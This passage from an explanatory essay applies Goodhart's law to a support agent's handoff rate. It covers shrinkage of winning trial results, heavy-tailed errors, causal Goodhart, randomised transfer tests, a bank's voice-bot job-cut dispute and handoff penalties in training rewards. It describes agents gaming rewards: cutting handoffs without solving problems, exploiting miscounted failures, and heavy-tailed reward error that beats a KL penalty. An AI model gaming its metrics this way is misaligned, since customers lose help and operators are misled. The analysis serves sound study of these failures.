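Choosing the version with the largest measured drop in handoff rate can be wrong if the versions had trials of different sizes. Suppose one version shows a 3-point drop after 600 conversations and another shows a 2-point drop after 9,600. Their shrinkage factors are 0.2 and 0.8, so the expected real drops are 0.6 and 1.6 points, and the second version is the better choice.

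It can also fail when switching has a cost. If retraining staff and rewriting help pages is only worthwhile for a drop of at least 2 points, relying on the measured drop of 2.64 would lead to a switch that isn't worthwhile, because the expected drop is only 1.32.

In the worst case, a larger true drop goes with a lower solved rate. The 0.6 is plausible if versions differ mainly in ability, but they may instead differ mainly in how readily they transfer hard cases. In the running example, each hard conversation that stays with the agent means 0.4 fewer solved problems on average. The winner's true drop of 1.32 points would then lower the solved rate by about 0.5 points, and the operator would have done better to pick a version at random.

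### How the tails change the answer

The calculation so far assumes normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. They are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show how much this assumption matters in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep the model in which the proxy equals the goal plus independent error, and ask whether proxy and goal remain correlated among the top-scoring options as selection gets stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the proxy further becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful.

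When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises at first as the proxy increases, then stays flat. If the error follows a power law instead, the expected goal rises and then falls, eventually to its value without selection.

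The reversal happens because an option with a low goal value needs a larger error to score above a high threshold. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the score typically exceeds the threshold. Among options above the threshold, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the running example, the measured drop has a correlation of only 0.42 with the solved rate, and the operator takes the top 5%. If the errors in the measured drop had power-law tails, picking the winner could easily be a mistake. But when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score usually indicates a very good option, and the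 proxy works better the harder one selects.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops this assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this gives the earlier shrinkage factor. In the running example, however, a version's gain in solved cases is correlated with the difference between its drop in handoffs and that gain. Ignoring sampling noise, the gain has variance 1, the difference has variance 0.8, and their covariance is −0.4. The formula gives 0.6 / 1, the same 0.6 points of gain per point of drop.

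The paper calls the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the proxy weakens among the top scorers. That conclusion assumes the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. When versions differ only in how readily they transfer hard cases, the error varies more than the goal and a + c is negative. The formula then gives −0.4, the loss per point in the example above, even though the tails are ordinary.

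The paper also constructs an example in which large errors are most likely when the goal is low. Selecting on the proxy in this example drives the goal towards its minimum, and faster when the error's tail is lighter. So how the error depends on the goal can matter more than how heavy its tail is.

### Heavy-tailed reward under a penalty for change

Rare errors have far more chances to be selected in training than in a trial of 20 versions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a standard safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's reply probabilities have moved from the original model's. Developers use this penalty when they train a language model on a reward learned from human ratings, hoping that keeping the model close to the original will stop it from exploiting errors in the reward.

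They prove that a KL penalty doesn't ensure real gains if the reward's error is heavy-tailed. A policy can behave almost exactly like the original but very occasionally give a reply with an enormous mistaken reward. Its average reward can be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays near zero and its replies are no more useful than before. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy arbitrarily useful. The same contrast appears, under slightly stronger conditions, when one keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold, so the KL penalty doesn't cause the failure.

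Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but their positive result assumes that errors are independent of usefulness, and they expect the two to be dependent in practice.

### Which tail a handoff metric has

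Each conversation adds either 0 or 1 to the count of handoffs, so no single conversation can dominate the average. With 2,400 conversations, the sampling noise is very close to normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and a reward for avoiding handoffs can be bounded. An agent can't halve a 40% handoff rate with a few extreme replies, because it has to change the outcome of a fifth of all conversations.

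Even when the reward is bounded, a policy can exploit it with only a small KL divergence from the original agent. Suppose the agent in the running example transfers at random, with a probability of 1/12 in easy cases and 7/8 in hard ones. A policy that never transfers but otherwise behaves the same has a KL divergence from that agent of ln(12/11) in easy cases and ln 8 in hard ones, or about 0.9 on average. A KL penalty loose enough to allow this policy would allow a handoff rate of zero, with a solved rate of 69%.

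Mismatch is more likely than sampling noise to have a heavy tail. Most versions of an agent differ by a point or so, but occasionally one has a fault that stops transfers from going through. Suppose this affects one version in a hundred and lowers the true handoff rate by 10 points, all of them hard cases that should have gone to staff. The solved rate then falls by 4 points. Among 20 versions, the chance of at least one such fault is 18%, and the operator will then almost certainly choose a faulty version. The other 82% of the time, the operator gains its 0.79 points. The expected result is a loss of about 0.1 points. Collecting more data would not prevent this, because the drop in handoff rate is real.

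There is some evidence that real product changes have heavy-tailed effects. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied 167 online experiments at Meta that the company later repeated with the same change on new samples. Correcting every result with one normal model pulled the biggest winners too far towards zero, because some of the large effects were real. These weren't experiments on support agents, and in most businesses a large real effect on the chosen metric is good news, whereas a large real drop in handoffs could come from a much better agent or a broken handoff button. An operator should therefore check how an outlying version behaves in actual conversations before deploying it.

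### Shrinking the winner's figure

The simplest correction is to multiply the measured drop by the shrinkage factor. The operator can calculate the sampling variance from the number of conversations, then subtract it from the variance of the measured rates to estimate the variance of the true rates, which in the example gives 2 − 1 = 1. This estimate is poor when there are only a few versions. Berman and colleagues note that shrinkage can also underestimate an option that really is far better than the rest.

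To deal with outliers, Mudd and colleagues shrink large results proportionally less. Their hybrid method replaces the fixed variance for the true effects with (M² + τ) / 4, where M is the measured effect and τ is the variance estimated from past experiments. With the example's figures, a drop of 10 points shrinks only to 9.6, whereas the ordinary rule would cut it to 5. However, the correction is weaker where the normal model was right, so the winner's 2.64 shrinks to 1.76 instead of 1.32. On Meta's repeated experiments, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error of the raw results by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%.

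Neither method removes mismatch. If a broken button produces a drop of 10 points, 9.6 is a good estimate of the drop but doesn't measure how many customers got help. Shrinkage also doesn't correct for every kind of selection. Mudd and colleagues distinguish choosing among different changes, where a well-calibrated model needs no further adjustment, from testing one change repeatedly and using only the trials that passed. An operator that retests the same prompt every month until it looks good, and reports only that month, needs a separate correction.

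The errors also accumulate across trials. Lee and Shen (2018), summarised in *MUSE* (2025), examined how adding up the effects of only the statistically significant experiments inflates the total. If the company in the example ran four such trials and added up the winners' measured drops, it would claim a total drop of 10.6 points when it could expect a real drop of about 5.3. This assumes that each trial started from a similar spread of versions and that the gains added up.

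### Testing the winner again

A fresh trial of the winner gives an unbiased estimate, because its luck in the first trial doesn't carry over. This method needs many conversations, though it doesn't require a model of how the versions vary. Another 2,400 conversations would give a margin of error of about 2 points, too wide to distinguish a real drop of 1.32 points from none. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 38,000 conversations, or nearly four months of this company's traffic.

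The operator could instead split the original trial, using half the conversations to choose the winner and the other half to estimate its handoff rate. The estimate is again unbiased, but the choice is worse. With 1,200 conversations per version used to choose, the expected real drop in the winner's handoff rate shrinks from 1.32 points to 1.08.

Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulations, some based on data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for online experiments. No method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting was best at removing bias when the options were close together. It splits the data in half, uses one half to choose an option and the other to estimate its performance, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected figure was good enough. To decide which option to deploy, they recommend using all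 the data and picking the top one. The methods' rankings for bias and average error hardly changed with yes-or-no outcomes, the kind a handoff count records.

An operator that needs a decision more than a forecast should usually choose a version using all the data, then report a shrunken estimate of its gain. A fresh trial is worth running when somebody will act on the number itself, for instance by cutting staff to match the predicted drop in transfers.

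### Using a second measure

A second measure can also detect mismatch if its errors are independent of those in the handoff rate. The containment rate's errors are not independent, because it is 100% minus the handoff rate. The re-contact rate is better but still not independent. A version that happened to get easy customers will have fewer handoffs and fewer returns, and customers who give up also lower both rates. The two measures therefore share some luck and some mismatch. Measuring the re-contact rate on new conversations removes the shared luck but not the shared mismatch.

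The reviewed solved rate comes closest to what the operator needs, if reviewers judge new conversations rather than the ones used to choose the version. Even then, confirming a gain as small as 0.8 points would take about 8,500 reviewed conversations, and more if the old version's rate were also uncertain. A review of only 1,400 conversations, with its margin of 2 points, would nearly always reveal the 4-point loss from a broken transfer.

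## Testing whether fewer handoffs cause better service

Once a version with fewer handoffs is in use, a review of solved cases can reveal that it serves customers worse. An operator would rather know before making the change, but its records only cover how the agent handled the conversations it kept under the old rules. Using those records to predict how the agent will handle conversations it used to transfer can easily lead to causal Goodhart.

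### Three ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three cases of causal Goodhart as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The operator acts at a different point in each graph.

In the shared-cause graph, one cause, such as case difficulty, affects both the proxy and the goal, and the operator acts on that cause. Suppose the company in the running example rewrites its billing pages so well that every hard case becomes an easy one. The agent still transfers one easy case in twelve, so the handoff rate falls from 40% to 8%, and the solved rate rises from 83% to 95%. But the agent and the staff solve easy cases equally often, so the handoff rate no longer predicts the solved rate, and reducing it to zero would not raise the solved rate further. This can happen without anyone misunderstanding anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils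 in general test-taking skills, after which their scores on two tests are likely to correlate less than before.

In the intermediary graph, the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate variable, and the operator acts on that variable. A customer with an unsolved problem often has to ask for a person before a transfer happens, so the customer's willingness to ask is an intermediary. If the agent announces a 40-minute wait whenever someone asks, fewer customers will insist, and if nobody insists, handoffs no longer depend on whether the agent helps. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this kind of intervention needn't affect the goal. In customer support, the effect depends on who stops asking. A customer disputing a charge may lose the money, but there is no harm to one who only needs a tracking number and asks for a person out of habit.

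The last graph shows metric manipulation, in which the operator sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else. A hidden transfer button comes close to this, whether it was hidden deliberately or a redesign pushed it off the screen. Handoffs fall regardless of what customers need, so the handoff rate no longer reflects their problems.

For handoffs, the graphs need one more arrow, from the transfer to the solution, because staff solve some of the problems they receive. To find out whether fewer handoffs would help, an operator has to estimate the effect this arrow represents.

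### A forecast for a 25% handoff rate

Suppose a manager at the company in the running example proposes cutting the handoff rate from 40% to 25%. The manager assumes that the agent will still solve 89.6% of the conversations it contains and staff 73.1% of those it transfers, and weights these percentages by the new shares:

0.75 × 89.6% + 0.25 × 73.1% = 85.5%.

On this forecast, the solved rate would rise by 2.5 points. To get there, the agent has to keep 1,500 more conversations. Only 500 of those it now transfers are easy, so suppose that the new rule makes it keep 1,500 more hard ones. The agent then has 5,500 easy and 2,000 hard conversations, and solves

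0.95 × 5,500 + 0.30 × 2,000 = 5,825.

Staff receive 500 easy and 2,000 hard conversations, and solve

0.95 × 500 + 0.70 × 2,000 = 1,875.

Together they solve 7,700 of the 10,000, so the solved rate falls from 83% to 77%.

| | Before | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff rate | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Solved, among contained | 89.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Solved, among transferred | 73.1% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
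| Solved in all | 83.0% | 85.5% | 77.0% |

The forecast is wrong because it doesn't account for difficulty. It implies that the chance of solving each of the 1,500 extra conversations rises from 73.1% to 89.6%, for a gain of 247 solved problems. But the 89.6% came from a group in which eleven out of twelve conversations were easy. For hard conversations, the chance drops from 70% to 30%, for a loss of 600 solved problems. The forecast is therefore too high by 847, the sum of the predicted gain and the actual loss.

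The company would solve 85% of problems if staff took every conversation and 69% if the agent did, so containment lowers that rate by 16 percentage points. When easy and hard cases are pooled, however, contained conversations look about 16 points better than transferred ones. Separating the records by difficulty would have prevented this mistake, because the agent does no better than the staff on easy cases and much worse on hard ones.

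The manager would not see the mistake in the records afterwards either. Even after the change, contained conversations have a higher solved rate than transferred ones (77.7% against 75.0%), which seems to support a further cut in handoffs. The staff's solved rate has also improved, because easy cases now make up a larger share of their work.

No transfer rule could have achieved the forecast. The best one would keep all 6,000 easy conversations and 1,500 hard ones, for a solved rate of 79%. An agent that learned to solve 70% of hard conversations would come close, with a solved rate of 85% under the manager's rule. The effect of a cut to 25% on service therefore depends on how the operator makes it.

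When Garrabrant first described causal Goodhart in 2017, he wrote that he couldn't think of a good AI example. He thought most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where the problem arises, and that those that did could easily avoid it. Manheim's follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, argues that causal mistakes by AI agents are a harder problem than people usually appreciate.

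Handoff rate seems to supply the missing example. A support agent acts in the relevant kind of environment, and because transferring a customer is one of its own actions, it can lower its handoff rate without solving anything. The error is easier to avoid in some cases than in others. Most people would see what is wrong with a missing button, but the 85.5% forecast is easier to accept because it uses accurate records and correct arithmetic. However, when a manager sets the transfer rule, the mistake is the manager's. It becomes an AI system's mistake if the agent has to work out for itself how to meet a target, such as transferring at most a quarter of its conversations.

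### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have met the same problem. When the outcome that matters is rare or slow to appear, a trial may measure a surrogate, an earlier sign that stands in for it. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. The drug was approved because it reduced the arrhythmias, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

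Statisticians named this kind of reversal the "surrogate paradox" in 2007 and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the formal criteria then in use. It can occur even when the surrogate affects the outcome rather than merely correlating with it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that a treatment can make the outcome worse on average even if it improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

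In customer support, the treatment is a change to the agent, the surrogate is a lower handoff rate and the outcome is a solved problem. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead, and they apply well to support agents too.

The treatment might harm the outcome directly, rather than through the handoff rate. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent sound more certain. Fewer customers ask for a person, but more receive wrong answers, including some who wouldn't have asked for a person under either prompt. Those wrong answers would lower the solved rate even if every avoided handoff were harmless.

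VanderWeele also asks whether something else might explain the association between surrogate and outcome. In the 25% forecast, difficulty did.

His remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate for different people from those whom the surrogate helps. The running example needs new figures to illustrate this. Suppose the company is short of staff, and so many customers with easy cases give up in the queue that staff solve only 60% of those cases. Keeping an easy conversation with the agent now raises the chance of solving it by 35 points, while keeping a hard one still lowers it by 40. Across all conversations, the average effect of containment is

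0.6 × 35 − 0.4 × 40 = +5 points.

So containment causes more solved problems on average, with no confounding. The operator then changes its transfer rule, and the agent keeps another 500 hard conversations. The handoff rate falls by 5 points and the solved rate by 2. Both links were beneficial on average, but the new rule affected only hard conversations, and containment helped only with easy ones.

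The paradox can't occur if there is no harmful direct effect, no confounding, and no mismatch between the people whose surrogate changes and the people it helps. Judging whether these conditions hold is partly subjective, and concluding that all three problems are probably absent increases confidence without proving that the paradox can't occur. *Novel Criteria* offers conditions that researchers can test on observed data. Support operators have the simpler option of testing the effect on the goal itself, which many medical researchers can't do. Operators can find out within about a week whether a problem was solved, at least for a sample of customers.

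### Randomising the transfer rule near its threshold

The agent transfers the conversations that are hardest for it, and a label such as "billing dispute" captures only part of what makes a case hard. The 500 hard conversations it keeps are therefore probably easier than the hard ones it transfers. If the agent could solve only 20% of the next 1,500, the solved rate at a 25% handoff rate would be 75.5% rather than 77%. Past records can't show how many it would solve, because they contain no examples of the agent handling those conversations, but a randomised test would produce some.

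The most efficient test includes only conversations that the old and new rules would treat differently. Suppose the current rule transfers a customer at the second request for a person, and the operator is considering waiting for a third. Customers who never ask twice get the same treatment under both rules, so their conversations provide no evidence about the effect of the change. When a customer asks a second time, the software can randomly either transfer the conversation immediately or let the agent continue.

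Focusing the test in this way greatly reduces the number of conversations to review. Suppose that 500 customers a month reach a second request, all with hard cases, and that none of them would ask a third time. The stricter rule would then lower the handoff rate from 40% to 35% and the solved rate from 83% to 81%. If the operator instead randomised all its customers between the two rules and compared overall solved rates, reviewers would have to judge about 5,800 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they judged only conversations with a second request, they would be comparing a solved rate of 70% under the current rule with 30% under the stricter one. Reviewing 100 of these in each group would give an estimated difference of about 40 points, with a margin of error of 13. Since these conversations make up 5% of the total, the overall solved rate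 would fall by 2 points, give or take 0.6.

The result applies only near the threshold. A test at the second request provides little information about customers who have asked five times, and none about fraud reports that go straight to staff. An operator that wants to cut the handoff rate a lot should therefore move in small steps and repeat the test at each one. If it cares only about solved problems, it should stop when the agent and staff solve problems equally often in conversations at the threshold. If staff time is scarce, it might reasonably go somewhat further, using the test to measure how many solved problems it gives up for each hour saved.

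### Randomising access to a person

A threshold test covers only customers who reach the threshold. Others might have wanted a human agent but didn't know they could ask for one. To include them, the operator can offer a human agent to a randomly chosen group of customers at the start of the conversation and handle the rest as usual.

Suppose the offer leads to transfers in 500 easy and 500 hard conversations that the agent would otherwise have kept. The offer group's handoff rate is then 50% instead of 40%, and its solved rate is 85% instead of 83%. Dividing the 2-point gain by the 10-point rise gives 0.2 additional solved problems per additional handoff. This estimate is valid only if the offer affects solving through transfers alone and doesn't discourage anyone from transferring. An offer that makes customers less patient with the agent would violate the first assumption.

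The figure of 0.2 is also an average of 0.4 for hard cases and zero for easy ones. An operator that separates the results by difficulty will learn that it should offer a person early in hard cases but doesn't need to in easy ones. It should classify cases using only information from before the agent's first reply, such as the topic or the value of the order. It shouldn't use the length of the conversation or the customer's mood at the end, because the agent influences both. A clumsy agent can turn an easy case into a long and angry conversation, and an operator that classified by length would then count the case as hard and blame its difficulty for the agent's failure.

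In both tests, reviewers should measure the solved rate the same way for every group, without knowing which group a conversation came from. The operator should compare the full groups as they were randomly assigned. If it instead compares contained with transferred conversations within the experiment, difficulty distorts the result as it did in the 25% forecast.

Giving some customers easier access to a person is also less risky than taking access away. Nobody should randomise whether a customer reporting a stolen card reaches a person, and California's 15-minute rule will limit experiments that keep customers from reaching staff.

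Even a well-run test can miss effects on the queue. If a small test group produces fewer transfers, the whole company's queue gets slightly shorter, which benefits test and control customers equally. A full rollout could free enough staff time to improve their work, much as ratings rose in the chats that Alibaba's workers handled alone. At a handoff rate of 35%, staff would need to solve 79% of the conversations they receive, instead of 74%, to keep the company's solved rate at 83%. That seems possible, but at a handoff rate of 25% they would need to solve 99%. An operator that expects a large effect on the queue can randomise whole teams or weeks instead of individual customers, though it will need a longer trial.

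### What causal models of handoff identify

*Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (Zhong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to add causal reasoning to existing models that decide when to transfer a conversation. It tests the addition on four sets of shopping conversations, each with between 3,500 and 10,000 dialogues. Every message is labelled "normal" or "transferable", and the model predicts the label.

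The model's causal graph starts with the dialogue, which affects the customer's sentiment and the handoff prediction. Sentiment affects the customer's overall satisfaction and an underlying "user state", which also affects the prediction. The prediction affects labour cost. The model uses the estimated user state to adjust its predictions, so that signs of a negative mood make a handoff more likely. A second component estimates the labour cost of the predicted handoffs, and training penalises the model for that cost.

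This graph has no arrow from the handoff to the customer's satisfaction, or to any measure of whether staff solved the problem. The model therefore can't estimate how a handoff affects the customer, however much data it receives. The researchers also assumed the graph without testing it, and nobody randomised any handoffs. Their "counterfactual" cost estimates are of how much staff work the model's own predictions would create. They don't compare what would happen to the same customer with and without a handoff.

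On the largest dataset, the full model predicted a transfer within one message of the labelled place 79.6% of the time by the paper's tolerance-based score, up from 75.8% for the model it builds on. An operator could use such predictions to find borderline conversations for a randomised test. But they don't estimate which transfers help, because a label records somebody's judgement that a person should take over.

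The evidence for lower labour cost is weaker. Zhong and colleagues measure "invalid cost" as the share of the model's errors that are needless transfers rather than missed ones. A model can therefore improve this figure by missing more of the transfers it should make. On one clothing dataset, the share fell from 59.0% to 53.4%, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed (67.3% to 67.5%). If that score refers to the "transferable" label, these figures imply that needless transfers fell from about 36% to 34% of all transfers made, while missed transfers rose from about 28% to 31% of those warranted. The data don't record what happens to customers in the missed cases, so they can't show whether this is a good trade. Zhong and colleagues concede that their cost component may not reflect true labour costs.

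### The Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls

A 2025 dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows what can happen when a company acts on a claimed reduction in staff workload. According to the Finance Sector Union, the bank put a voice bot on its enquiries line in June. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes the bot as a triage system that identifies what a caller wants and passes the call to a specialist where appropriate. In late July, the bank confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs as part of a shift towards AI (Reuters, 2025). According to ITPro, it justified the cuts by saying that the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week.

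The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that members called the bank's claim "an outright lie". Members said calls were increasing, and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

On 21 August the bank reversed its decision. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's statement that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that this error meant the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the affected employees choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

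That statement admits a mistake about the jobs. It doesn't mention call volumes, withdraw the figure of 2,000 or say that the bot failed. The union says management also admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. Press accounts of a further concession go back to the Australian Financial Review but differ on what the bank conceded. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank conceded calls had risen, whereas HR Leader reports that it admitted the 2,000-call reduction was "not the case". The difference matters because a rise in calls wouldn't by itself disprove the reduction.

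Suppose staff took 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived. Demand then grew by 4,000 calls for unrelated reasons, and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them. Staff now take 52,000 calls, which is 2,000 more than before but 2,000 fewer than they would have taken without the bot. With these invented figures, the bank's claim about the bot and the union's claims about workload and jobs would all be correct. Calls could equally have fallen by 2,000 in a quiet month without the bot contributing anything.

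The bank could have distinguished these possibilities by sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff. It could then have compared how many calls per thousand callers reached a person in each group, including repeat calls over the following week. To decide on redundancies, it would also have needed a forecast of total demand, because even a bot that works well makes no one redundant if demand grows faster than the bot's contribution. The public accounts do not show how the bank arrived at 2,000 or whether callers got their problems solved.

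Two thousand calls a week is also a small number for a bank of this size. According to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), the bank's new service platform was handling more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month by July 2026. Two thousand calls a week is about 0.4% of that. If traffic was similar in 2025, ordinary weekly variation could easily have produced or hidden a change of that size. The bank says the new platform is resolving more enquiries from start to finish. Since the platform replaced several older systems at once, a comparison with the previous year would again mix the effect of the software with changes in what customers were asking for.

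## Putting a handoff penalty into the training reward

The Commonwealth Bank cited a drop in calls after its voice bot had entered service. An operator can also discourage handoffs during training by reducing the agent's reward each time it transfers a customer. The size of that reduction then determines which customers reach a person, even if nobody has written a transfer rule.

### How an agent learns from a reward

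In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For a support agent, the state is the conversation so far, along with any records the agent has looked up. An action is its next move, such as asking a question, issuing a refund or transferring the customer. The customer's response produces a new state. Training adjusts the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected total reward over a conversation. Developers often multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step that came before it, so that early rewards count for more.

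In GRPO, a common training method, the agent handles the same opening request several times. The training software compares the rewards and makes the choices from the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that end in a transfer score lower, transfers become rarer, whether or not the customer needed one.

The simplest reward with a handoff term is

R = S − c × H,

where S is 1 if the problem is solved and 0 otherwise, H is 1 if the agent transfers the conversation and 0 otherwise, and c is the charge per handoff.

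An operator might penalise handoffs because staff time costs money. It might also want to guide the agent's learning, since an agent that transfers nearly everyone gets little practice at solving problems. These reasons call for different penalties, and a penalty meant only to guide learning can change what the agent ends up learning.

### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

In a well-known failure of reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) give a simplified example in which each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then earns a net 1 point, so a rider that repeats this for long enough collects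 more than the 100 for arriving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Suppose developers assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The theorem states that every policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and vice versa.

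With γ = 1, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once over a whole conversation, so only the first and last remain. The theorem requires the end state to have a potential of zero in this case, which leaves a total of −Φ(start). Every policy's expected total reward changes by this same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Klassen's slides prove the general case by showing that the value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s). This holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

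For a support agent, Φ could be the estimated chance that the customer's problem will be solved. Suppose this is 0.5 at the start and 0.7 once the agent has the order number. The agent then receives a reward of 0.2 for getting the number and nothing for asking for it again. A flat bonus of 0.2 per question would reward the agent for asking questions forever.

A fixed penalty of c per handoff can't be written as a potential-based reward. Potential-based rewards add up to the same total for every conversation that starts in the same state, whereas the penalty adds up to −c if the agent transfers the customer and 0 if it doesn't. Giving the "transferred" state a potential of −c wouldn't help, because the agent would lose c on entering that state and get it back when the conversation ended.

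*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that the potential form is necessary. Any other addition may make a worse policy optimal unless developers know more about the environment, though it does not always do so. In the running example, a small charge makes the agent keep easy cases and transfer hard ones, which gives the highest possible solved rate of 85%. A larger charge changes which policy is optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

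### When the charge belongs in the reward

If the operator cares about staff costs as well as solved problems, a handoff penalty is part of its goal. The penalty should then equal the cost of the staff time a handoff takes, in the same units as the reward for a solved case.

Suppose a solved case is worth $20 to the company and a transfer uses $5 of staff time. The right charge is 5/20, or 0.25. Transferring a hard case raises the chance of solving it by 0.4, which is worth $8, so the agent should still transfer it. If staff time cost $10 per transfer, the agent should keep hard cases, and the solved rate would fall to 69%. That would be harsh on customers, but if $20 covered everything a solved case was worth, it would not be a Goodhart failure, because the operator would have chosen to solve fewer problems to save money.

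A single fixed penalty is only an approximation. Blocking a stolen card may take three minutes and settling a disputed charge 20, so a penalty per minute of staff time would be more accurate. A handoff also does more harm when the queue is long, because it then delays other customers.

### How large a charge keeps hard cases from staff

With a reward of 1 for a solved case and a penalty of c for a handoff, the agent's expected reward on a hard case is 0.30 if it keeps the case and 0.70 − c if it transfers it. It therefore transfers hard cases only when c is below 0.4. On an easy case, the expected reward is 0.95 if the agent keeps it and 0.95 − c if it transfers it, so any positive penalty makes the agent keep easy cases.

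This threshold holds only if the reward reflects every outcome correctly. Suppose half of all customers with unsolved problems never come back, and the operator's records count them as solved. Before the handoff penalty, a hard case that stays with the agent then earns 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 on average, and one that goes to staff earns 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. The difference, and therefore the threshold, shrinks to 0.2.

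| Hard cases | Agent keeps | Agent transfers | Transfers while |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records are accurate | 0.30 | 0.70 − c | c < 0.4 |
| Half of all failures count as solved | 0.65 | 0.85 − c | c < 0.2 |
| Half of the agent's failures count as solved; staff's records are accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 − c | c < 0.05 |

The last row could easily occur in practice if staff have to confirm the outcome before closing a case but the agent doesn't. If more than 57% of its failures counted as solved, the agent would keep hard cases even without a handoff penalty.

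A correctly calculated charge can therefore produce the wrong policy. With the charge of 0.25 and accurate records, the agent transfers hard cases. If the records wrongly count half of all failures as solved, the agent keeps the hard cases, and the true solved rate falls from 85% to 69%. The company saves $20,000 a month in staff time but loses 1,600 solved cases worth $32,000. Its dashboard shows no handoffs and a solved rate of 84.5%, close to the true rate when the agent transferred hard cases.

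### Penalising wrong answers too heavily

An operator that worries about wrong answers can make the opposite mistake by deducting p whenever the agent keeps a case and fails to solve it, but nothing when staff fail. An easy case then earns 0.95 − 0.05p if the agent keeps it and 0.95 − c if the agent transfers it. With a handoff penalty c of 0.25, any p above 5 makes the agent transfer easy cases as well as hard ones, and with a penalty of 0.05, any p above 1 does.

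The agent then transfers all 10,000 conversations. If staff could keep up, the solved rate would be 85%, the same as when they handled only the 4,000 hard cases. The company would spend an extra $30,000 a month on staff time without solving any more problems. In practice, the longer queue would probably lower the solved rate.

Applying the same deduction to staff failures removes this incentive. In easy cases, the rewards for handing off and not handing off again differ only by the handoff charge, and the threshold for hard cases rises to 0.4 × (1 + p). A larger deduction for the agent's errors makes sense only if they do more harm than staff failures, for instance when the agent sends a customer's refund to the wrong account. The deduction should then equal the extra harm, just as the handoff charge should equal the cost of staff time.

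### Using a limit instead of a fixed charge

A particular handoff rate is also hard to reach with a fixed charge. In the running example, the best policy's rate drops from 40% to zero as the charge passes 0.4, and no charge reliably gives 25%. Real cases vary more gradually in difficulty, but the operator still has to find the right charge by trial and error. The operator can instead set a limit on handoffs and let the training software adjust the charge.

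Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, tried this approach at the Chinese company Meituan with an agent that deals with food-delivery complaints. Their method, InteractCS-RL, limits vouchers rather than handoffs. The agent can only chat or issue a voucher, and the researchers wanted vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. The reward for each turn combines three terms:

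- the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation;
- a language model's assessment of that turn against principles such as gathering the facts before offering compensation;
- a deduction of λ if the agent issues a voucher in that turn.

The deduction λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for finding the best solution under a limit. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J_R − λ × (J_C − δ),

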